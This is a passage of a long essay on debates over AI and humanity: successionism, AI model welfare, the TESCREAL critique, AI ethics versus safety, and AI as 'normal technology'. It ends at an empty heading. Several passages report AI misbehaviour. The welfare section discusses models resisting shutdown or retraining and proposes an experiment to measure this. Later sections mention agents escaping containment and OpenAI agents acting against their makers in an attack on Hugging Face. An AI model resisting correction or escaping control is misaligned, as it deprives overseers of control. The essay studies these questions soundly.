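Sigal Samuel answers the successionists in Vox by arguing that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". On this view, nobody can judge humans obsolete from a standpoint outside the universe. She does not want to stop the species from changing, because people have always changed themselves. Farming altered the shape of the human jaw, and algorithms are altering how people pay attention. She therefore wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes are worth making.

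The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar argument in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who propose to manage humanity for the greater good, and thought the right question for anyone who favoured the plan was "Which side are you on?" Loyalty of this kind is a good reason to refuse to disappear, but it does not entitle us to treat others however we like. A father may save his own daughter before a stranger's, but he may not torture the stranger's daughter. If machines became conscious, they too would be individuals whose lives were valuable to them.

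Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. The word invites people to rank humans and machines on one scale, as Faggella does when he imagines an AI that is above man "as man is above rodents".

The Catholic Church teaches that people have dignity because God created them in his image, a basis for human worth that no machine could outdo. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, says this dignity does not depend on skills or intellectual achievements. It also calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, drew on the same tradition when he said that God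 gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

People without religious faith can accept part of this. Hardly anyone thinks that a clever adult has a greater right to live than a baby, so intelligence cannot be what gives people their worth. This is a strong reply to Faggella but a weaker one to a utilitarian, who ranks beings by how much they can enjoy or suffer. Samuel finds the pope's answer insufficient because it does not say which changes to human nature people should accept. The duty to "remain" human, as the pope puts it, would rule out replacement, but it is little help in deciding whether to accept a brain implant.

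Connor Williams is more concerned with who should lead the opposition. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), he argues that humanists should lead it because effective altruism is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. He has a large potential following, since a handover is extremely unpopular with the public. But humanists disagree about implants, gene editing and much else, and are united mainly by their opposition to a handover.

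### The welfare of AI models

Companies have to decide how people may treat AI models before philosophers settle whether machines are conscious. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases. Users can still lose their temper, write dark fiction and do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

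The ban is easy to defend as a precaution. If there is even a small chance that a model can suffer, stopping pointless cruelty could prevent harm, and it barely restricts users. The ban also doesn't commit Anthropic to successionism, just as laws against cruelty to dogs don't commit anyone to giving dogs political power. Concern for AI welfare can even be a reason to build fewer AIs, since a company that can copy minds could create a million that suffer.

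Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about free will, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. But he disagrees with Anthropic about AI welfare, arguing that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In 2025 he warned that systems which merely seem conscious would lead people to campaign for their rights, and by December 2026 he was calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous". His reason, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), is that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters.

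A model that has learned to give weight to its own interests might treat being switched off or retrained as an injury and try to prevent it. But this is an objection to a way of training models, whereas the October ban restricts users. Anthropic could enforce the ban without teaching its models anything about their welfare, although later models may well learn about the ban from public text. The danger also would not show that models feel nothing. If they can suffer, keeping them from thinking about it would make them easier to manage but would not reduce their suffering.

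A developer could test Suleyman's prediction by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also learns from documents saying that its welfare matters. The developer could then compare how often each copy resists correction or shutdown.

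## Do these philosophies form one ideology? The TESCREAL debate

Transhumanists, rationalists, longtermists and accelerationists disagree about many things, including how fast to build AI and whether it should replace us. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that these groups belong to one movement. In 2023 they named it TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence".

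Torres was once part of the movement. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) recounts how Torres grew up evangelical, left that faith, took up transhumanism to fill "a religion-shaped hole", and is now an "ardent apostate" from transhumanism too.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies drive the attempt to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), they drew on the leading figures' writings, press investigations of those figures' projects and finances, and histories of eugenics. They conclude that the seven philosophies descend from Anglo-American eugenics and share people, institutions and a vision of a posthuman future. They also conclude that this bundle drives the race to AGI and helps companies excuse the harm the race causes. The claims about ancestry and influence need separate evidence, because the origins of a set of ideas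 do not determine how much it influences companies.

### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock, into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers encouraged childbearing among people they considered fit and tried to prevent it among others. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people's traits within one generation. Gebru and Torres treat the TESCREAL philosophies as examples of the second wave and think these philosophies kept the prejudices of the first.

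The link between transhumanism and eugenics through Julian Huxley is well documented. Seen & Unseen describes him as an unwavering promoter of eugenics, even after the Second World War, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia, which explains the paper to a general audience, says he developed transhumanism during that presidency, but his essay on transhumanism came out two years before it began. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, and nobody thinks this makes wildlife conservation eugenic. A defender of the thesis can fairly answer that improving the human species is much closer to eugenics than conservation is. But that answer relies on the resemblance between the ideas, and Huxley's biography adds little to it.

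The evidence about later figures is more damaging. Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages from the Extropians' mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. Nick Bostrom sent the list an email that claimed black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. When the email resurfaced in 2023, he apologised and said he repudiated it. Torres, who found the email, objects in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Bostrom never withdrew the claim about race and intelligence.

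Torres also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children until humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". The quotation omits important context, because Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is too slow for the fertility trend to matter before other developments overtake it.

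The preoccupation with IQ continued after the Extropians. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a system for scoring people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, candidates lost points for an IQ of 100 and gained them only for an IQ above 120. The system also gave a low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI.

This history doesn't make the philosophies false. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, and a survey of AI researchers is no worse for using them. An idea's origin counts against it when the argument for it still contains the original mistake, or when people have adopted it without checking it. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test has no premise about race, and it would work equally well whoever had thought of it. The history is a better reason to distrust particular judgements, such as which traits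 parents should select in an embryo or which applicants are worth funding, because prejudice can influence them without anyone stating it as a premise.

Effective altruism fits the genealogy worst. It began with a focus on global poverty, and about half the money its organisations move still goes to global health. Many early eugenicists complained that charity kept the wrong people alive. Some of the movement's staff may think too much about IQ, but it buys bed nets for some of the poorest children in the world, which is roughly what those eugenicists warned against.

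In *TESCREAL*, an entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, Torres has since added nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a second origin of these philosophies. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares the aims of the old eugenicists with those of Peter Thiel, who told an interviewer that he wanted people to be able to change their heart, their mind and their whole body. The ambition to remake humanity is similar, but Thiel was talking about what people may do to themselves, whereas the eugenicists decided which other people should have children.

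### Who belongs to the bundle

How far the movements overlap depends on who counts as a member, and Torres's Truthdig article defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways. The first definition is someone who endorses most or all of the seven philosophies, and the later one is anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Under the first, any two TESCREALists share at least one philosophy, because each holds at least four of the seven. Under the second, they may share none. For example, a rationalist who gives to malaria charities and an Extropian who believes in cosmism would both qualify.

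The seven ideologies on the TESCREAL list also overlap. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism. An Extropian is therefore linked to two of the ideologies, Extropianism and transhumanism, whatever else he believes.

The leading figures in these movements do overlap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky went on to found LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and helped found two institutes that study existential risk. Vitalik Buterin has funded one of them, the Future of Life Institute, as well as MIRI.

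But a search for people who connect several movements can find them whether or not the movements share a creed. To learn whether they do, a researcher would have to ask ordinary members of each movement which of the seven philosophies they accept. The nearest thing to this is the effective altruists' own survey, in which they were divided over the importance of the far future. Brennan adds that an effective altruist can easily be persuaded to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. So the people around Bostrom and Yudkowsky may form one intellectual circle, while a large part of effective altruism lies outside it.

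### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

Gebru and Torres place both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen in the bundle, and for a while Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. The table, which largely follows Brennan, shows where the two men agree and differ.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Are human minds special or unique? | No | No |
| Should intelligence descended from humanity spread to the stars? | Yes | Yes |
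| How much could AI change? | It could kill everyone or rebuild the solar system | About as much as the internet did |
| How likely is it to kill everyone? | Almost certain with present methods | Very unlikely |
| What should people do? | Stop | Build faster |

The third row comes from remarks Brennan made to Religion News Service in 2026, which suggest that the two men have less in common than it once seemed. Brennan's earlier essay had listed the belief that the future will soon get very strange as one of their shared assumptions.

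Neither policy depends on settling space. Without that goal, Yudkowsky would still want to stop a technology that he expects to kill eight billion people, and Andreessen would still want the medicines and the economic growth. Both policies do depend on the premise that something other than a human can think, since otherwise nobody would fear or hope for superintelligence. But many scientists with no interest in Extropianism hold that premise too. The two men differ in their estimate of the danger, which none of the philosophies in the acronym determines.

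Torres accepts that effective altruists and effective accelerationists disagree, but calls it a family quarrel, mainly about timing. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future, but the disagreement about timing matters most to a government deciding whether to permit a training run.

Brennan explains the case better, by distinguishing what people believe from the premises of the conversation they are having. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on very little, both take voting, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law for granted. A name for these shared premises would help the peasant, and "liberal democracy" is a good one. In the same way, TESCREAL can help an outsider see what people in Silicon Valley leave unsaid. But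 two liberal democrats can still vote differently on a tax, and Brennan says Torres is wrong to treat everyone who accepts one of the TESCREAL ideas as if they believed all the rest.

### The charge of conspiracy thinking

James Hughes, the advocate of democratic transhumanism, and the researcher Eli Sennesh made a harsher criticism in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They share some of the hostility towards technology billionaires, but argue that Gebru and Torres make a loose collection of ideas look like a reactionary plot and ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy. They want the left to have its own account of the future, and fear that condemning the whole subject will leave it to the billionaires. They were still discussing the acronym's flaws on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

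Hughes himself is good evidence for the point about politics. The word "conspiracy" is less fair, because a conspiracy theory claims that people are secretly coordinating, whereas Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published writing and acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

The thesis does share one weakness with conspiracy theories: it's hard to say what would count against it. Torres includes effective accelerationists, although they mock effective altruists and are not in the acronym. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The man charged with the attack had cited Yudkowsky's influence. Andreessen blamed "an apocalypse cult", while Yudkowsky, who condemned the violence, put some of the blame on accelerationists. Torres commented that family disputes can be vicious. If friendship and hatred between these groups both count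 as evidence that they are related, then how they treat each other cannot test the thesis.

### What drives the race

Torres now presents the bundle as the root cause of the AGI race, arguing that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The 2023 article was more cautious, describing Microsoft and Google as "of course driven by the profit motive" and the ideology as an equally important factor.

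The ambition to build machines that rival human intelligence is older than the TESCREAL bundle. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart observe at the start of *Unsocial Intelligence* that it has shaped AI research since the field began. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which is also critical of the goal, cites the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues as having it in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism.

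The philosopher Seth Lazar made a general version of this criticism in 2026, telling Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands in the history of AI that do not fit. He also said that it had received little serious engagement because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the framework is fairly new and increasingly used, and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres added that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this dangerous. This reply answers the complaint about tone but not the one about history, because growing use of the framework does not show that it is accurate.

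Torres could argue more convincingly that most AI researchers spent decades on narrower problems, and that people from the bundle helped make general intelligence a respectable aim again. Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it. So the philosophies may explain why a few founders set out to build AGI in the 2010s, when there was little money in it. They explain much less about why investors fund it now, because investors can want a return without knowing anything about these philosophies.

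The remaining claim is that the pursuit of AGI excuses harm. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because there is no list of things it should and should not do. They would rather researchers built "well-scoped" systems with a defined purpose. A company can use a set of X-rays to test a program that reads them, but there is no comparable test for a model that people may use as a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. This is a serious engineering argument, and it does not depend on Huxley's connection to these philosophies. Its weakness is that it would also apply to the personal computer, which people made safer one use at a time.

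Gebru and Torres add that talk of saving humanity lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they release unsafe products and escape responsibility for them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the apparent inevitability of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Wallens (2026) goes further in *Red Lines*, arguing that the warnings of extinction conceal reactionary aims. The harms to workers and users that these critics describe are often well documented. There is less evidence that the philosophy protected the companies, such as a case that a regulator dropped because a company had talked about existential risk. Some of the people giving the warnings are also former employees, who no longer have a product to protect.

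### The comparison with religion

Torres calls the bundle a secular religion, invented by "a bunch of 20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the hope that faith had given other people. Transhumanists hope for eternal life, and companies such as Alcor will freeze the bodies of those who die too soon, in the hope of a kind of resurrection. In these philosophies, superintelligence is an all-powerful being that will bring paradise or destroy the world. Scholars noticed these parallels with religion long before the acronym existed. The Social Science Research Council draws on Robert Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), which studied the promises of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and points out that in AI narratives, as in many Jewish and Christian ones, a time of upheaval comes before the new Eden.

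The comparison with religion helps explain the creed-like "we believe" that The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) notes in Andreessen's manifesto. It also helps explain the bitterness between groups that outsiders can barely tell apart. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likens these groups to sects. Brennan, who knows people at Anthropic and people who think Anthropic is part of the problem, remarks that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran, and describes parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

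The political theorist Elke Schwarz warns in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?* that if something is sacred, "it's worth doing the worst things for". Epstein likewise thinks each side is confident enough to justify almost anything. The attack on Altman's home was a small test of these claims. Most advocates of AI safety denounced the attack, although many of them believe his company may kill everyone. One case cannot show whether Schwarz and Epstein are right, but a movement that put its cause above every rule would have reacted differently.

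Comparing a forecast to religious prophecy doesn't show whether the forecast is true. In the 1950s, the fear of nuclear war resembled the Book of Revelation, with fire from the sky and a few survivors, but the missiles were real. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, concludes that Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 is a religious vision, not an economic claim. But Kahn also says that there is no particular reason to expect AI to abolish money. This objection does bear on whether the prediction is true, and it would be just as strong if the prediction came from a central bank and had no religious overtones. Musk's prediction is also dated, so anyone can check it in 2036.

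The comparison to religion also means different things to different writers. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, treats the resemblance itself as a fault, asking why anyone would bet the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, writes for a Catholic magazine and calls the movement an "ape of Catholicism", so he presumably objects to this faith rather than to faith in general. Brennan objects to neither, saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if this is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion".

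Some scholars of religion use the comparison more modestly. The researcher van Geuns, quoted in The Immanent Frame, offers "AI secular religion" as a term for "where to look when humans assign miracles to a coming age". Scholars can use the term this way to examine rituals, prophets and promises without judging whether the miracles will happen.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' web forum, also traces what Gebru and Torres say about utopia and apocalypse to earlier sources. It identifies these as theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century, which it says have influenced much of the political left. Even if this history is right, it does not show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, just as Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society does not show that Bostrom is wrong.

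## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and Torres accuse AI companies of using talk of saving humanity to escape responsibility. A broader criticism is that even sincere warnings of extinction may draw attention and money away from the harm AI already does. Many people who make this criticism belong to the AI ethics tradition, which distrusts promises of utopia too. A newer school also rejects predictions of both utopia and doom, because it regards AI as a normal technology.

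### AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study the harm that AI does in ordinary use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The programs were under human control, but they worked much better for some people than for others. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) points out that such harms long predate ChatGPT, and cites Virginia Eubanks's work on the "digital poorhouse" that automation can create.

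The two research communities would ask different questions about the same system. Suppose a welfare office buys a program to detect fraud. A safety researcher might ask whether the program pursues the goal the office set. An ethicist might ask why the office looks for fraud among the poor rather than among tax evaders, and how people the program wrongly accuses can appeal.

The European organisation AlgorithmWatch also investigates working conditions for the people who train AI, the spread of data centres, and chatbots that give voters false information. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that it concentrates on imbalances of power between companies, governments and the communities they affect. Many remedies for present harms are laws that need no code, such as a ban on facial recognition in public places. Engineers sometimes complain that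 they cannot turn a demand for "justice" into code, which is a fair criticism of some research papers.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the other position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

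Their main argument is that a new capability affects the economy slowly. Companies first have to build useful products, and then other organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

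Medicine has similar delays. If finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes seven, an AI that found the drug in an afternoon would cut the total from twelve years to seven. Thorstad's bottlenecks slow AI research itself, but these delays occur outside the AI laboratory and would remain even after an intelligence explosion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that people should ask how to make the trials faster.

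The economic record so far supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The journalist Derek Thompson, who calls their essay one of the best things he has read about AI, notes that jobs and wages are still rising even for radiologists, who once seemed easy to replace. But he worries more than they do about AI's dangers. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change.

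They therefore make a separate argument about safety. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent, and rival countries can match the best systems within months, so they prefer resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. Resilience is a good answer to human attackers but is less reassuring about AI agents that act against their makers' wishes, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face, since such agents can also act before anyone adopts them.

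The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's whole approach. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that an intelligence explosion will begin within 2 to 10 years and make AI capable enough to overcome the obstacles their argument relies on.

### Their response to 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. In September he replied to people who saw signs of an intelligence explosion in an Anthropic chart of how much work AI had automated. He pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep the parts of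 a job that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

He does see a danger in AI developing AI without human oversight, and thinks governments should regulate that rather than how much computing power a company uses. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

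In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has lost patience with sceptics in general. He recalls that his colleagues used to say they would worry when AI agents escaped containment or solved the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes. He complains that now that such things have happened, people deny ever doubting them and name a new feat that would change their minds.

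Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to adopt their view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them, and by the same reasoning, brilliant mathematics does not refute it. But the qualifier "unless and until" means that the event the other side fears would not count against their framework. The tests of open-ended research are more informative, because the researchers plan to repeat them with better models, and a series of good papers would count against their view.

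Narayanan finds that people hear "normal" in the label "normal technology" and assume they know what he means. Watters (2026), a critic of AI, rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, so the objections don't come only from people who expect superintelligence.

### The charge and the reply

The charge of distraction became prominent in 2023, after two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a passage in which the editorial called such talk fearmongering.

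AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful case, and accepts that long-term risks deserve attention. Loi and colleagues object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then ask how to align it instead of which systems they want. They also argue that longtermists cannot weigh present harms fairly, because in their calculations future generations outweigh any violation of rights today. And they think the subject is convenient for companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

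The argument about future generations works against strong longtermism, but not against people who fear for those already alive. The argument about profits applies to safety research, which a company can do while selling its products, but not to calls for a slowdown, which would cost companies money. Loi and colleagues also suggest that forecasters neglect slower routes to disaster, in which abuses of rights weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against serious threats. They admit that this needs evidence. If they are right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk.

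Häggström replies that the total attention paid to AI's dangers can grow. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year on those dangers, 70 about ethics and 30 about safety. If the total is fixed, 30 more articles about safety leave only 40 about ethics. But if warnings of extinction make editors more interested in AI generally, they might print 160 articles, 60 about safety and 100 about ethics. Readers would then see more about ethics than before, even though its share had fallen from 70% to 62.5%.

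He also finds the hostility one-sided, because safety researchers rarely ask ethicists to be quiet, while ethicists often say that talk of extinction should stop. He thinks ethicists first need to show that the danger is not real, and that few of them try. He is right that silence about a real danger of extinction would be reckless, but even a real danger can get too much attention, so his argument does not settle whether warnings distract from other concerns. His guesses about why ethicists dismiss the danger, such as their political leanings, are even less help in settling this, and he himself calls them speculative.

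His best argument for an alliance comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noted in 2022 that users could easily trick ChatGPT into producing racist slurs or drug recipes. People who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it both need companies to be able to control their systems.

The charge of distraction combines claims about what the public worries about, what researchers work on and what lawmakers have time for, and the evidence on each is different.

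### Public concern

The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

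Participants read five headlines with short introductions, except for the control group, which read none. One group saw only warnings of existential risk, another only immediate harms and a third only benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

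The warnings raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much people's ratings of those harms differed from the control group's.

| Question about immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
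|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so about three would pass the usual threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore applied a stricter standard, which only the rise of 0.18 clearly met. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed that standard, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Judging by that study's figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

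People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström cites, even found that reading about AI safety increased support for addressing problems in AI ethics.

This is good evidence that a warning does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about distraction, because the survey reminded participants of those problems. Someone who had stopped thinking about biased software could still rate it a serious danger when asked. Participants could also give every danger a ten without choosing between them, whereas a front page has room for only a few stories. Some of the experiments asked people to rank the risks, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

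Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. By 2024 many participants in the control group had presumably already read about extinction, which would make any lasting effect hard to detect. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

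### Research effort

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far AI safety and AI ethics researchers have separated. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

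One study found that 83.1% of collaborations among AI safety and AI ethics researchers stayed within one community. Based on the study's separate figures for each community, about 47 of every 100 collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined one of each. If researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about 51 of every 100 collaborations would have stayed within one community.

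The divide is real, but other results make it look less deep. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Chains of co-authors no more than five steps long connected 16.9% of pairs of authors from opposite sides, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics. The safety keywords also included "jailbreaking" and "explainability", so many of the safety papers have nothing to do with extinction.

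Even complete separation between the two fields would not prove that one takes resources from the other. Heart specialists and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, but that does not mean cancer research takes resources from cardiology. The sample contained 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. Proving that safety displaces ethics would require evidence that ethics lost money or people because safety gained them.

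Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety. This spending displaced work on AI ethics only if the money would otherwise have gone there, and the funder's other priorities suggest that much of it might have gone to pandemics or malaria instead. Loi and colleagues also examined job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025, and found fewer openings for research on AI's effects on society than for work on more speculative dangers. This evidence is more relevant because both kinds of work at a company draw on the same research budget. But one month's advertisements cannot show whether research on AI's effects on society had shrunk.

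Häggström cites an analysis by Grunewald which found that, by most of its measures, attention and resources for AI ethics grew in the rest of 2023 after the open letters that spring. ChatGPT had already made AI a popular subject, so the increase might have been even larger without the letters.

### Lawmakers' attention

Distraction is most plausible among lawmakers, because legislatures sit for a limited number of days, but the evidence about them is also the thinnest. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety includes protection from discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. The meaning of "safety" had clearly widened, but this does not show that one concern had replaced the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with both civil rights and biological weapons. In the month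 before he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several against deepfakes.

Loi and colleagues point to a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but it does not show what Katz advised or whether the senators neglected anything as a result.

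Some politicians have openly resisted the focus on extinction. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The paper argues that even the usual list of immediate harms overlooks much of what happens in poorer countries, and mentions the misinformation that spread in Kenya before chatbots existed.

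Roytburg and Miller think official reports now reproduce the split between researchers, and say the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias. That criticism is too harsh, since the January 2025 edition has sections on bias, privacy and jobs.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that fear could also mislead governments into neglecting resilience, because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than asking the whole of society to prepare. On this account, fear would draw attention away from the dull work of repairing software and strengthening public health, rather than from AI ethics.

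A proper test would count hearings, bills and staff time on discrimination, surveillance and labour before and after spring 2023, and compare legislatures that heard many warnings of extinction with those that heard few. It would also look for protections that lawmakers dropped to make room for rules about catastrophe. The critics have so far offered examples of access and changes in vocabulary, but no case of a protection dropped for this reason.

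## How the ideas reached the AI companies

The founders of the leading AI companies explained their reasons more fully than lawmakers, who seldom record why they took up one danger rather than another. The founders' explanations appear in blog posts, grant reports and emails that came out in court.

### The founders

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he said on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis reached Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

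Sam Altman shared this worry, writing in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI started in December as a non-profit. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces OpenAI's founding to the "doomer" canon, and Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start openai".

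Yudkowsky did not want anyone to rush into building such a machine. Altman's case for starting a new AI company added a premise to Yudkowsky's warning, that somebody would build the machine anyway. The people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 reasoned similarly. The argument may be sound for each founder, but acting on it helps make the premise true, because each new company gives the others another rival to fear.

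Fear of superintelligence helps to explain why OpenAI's founders chose to start an AI organization. Ambition was a likelier motive than profit, since OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell in 2015, and by 2017 Musk was asking for initial control of a for-profit version. But an ambitious person could have started many other kinds of company.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

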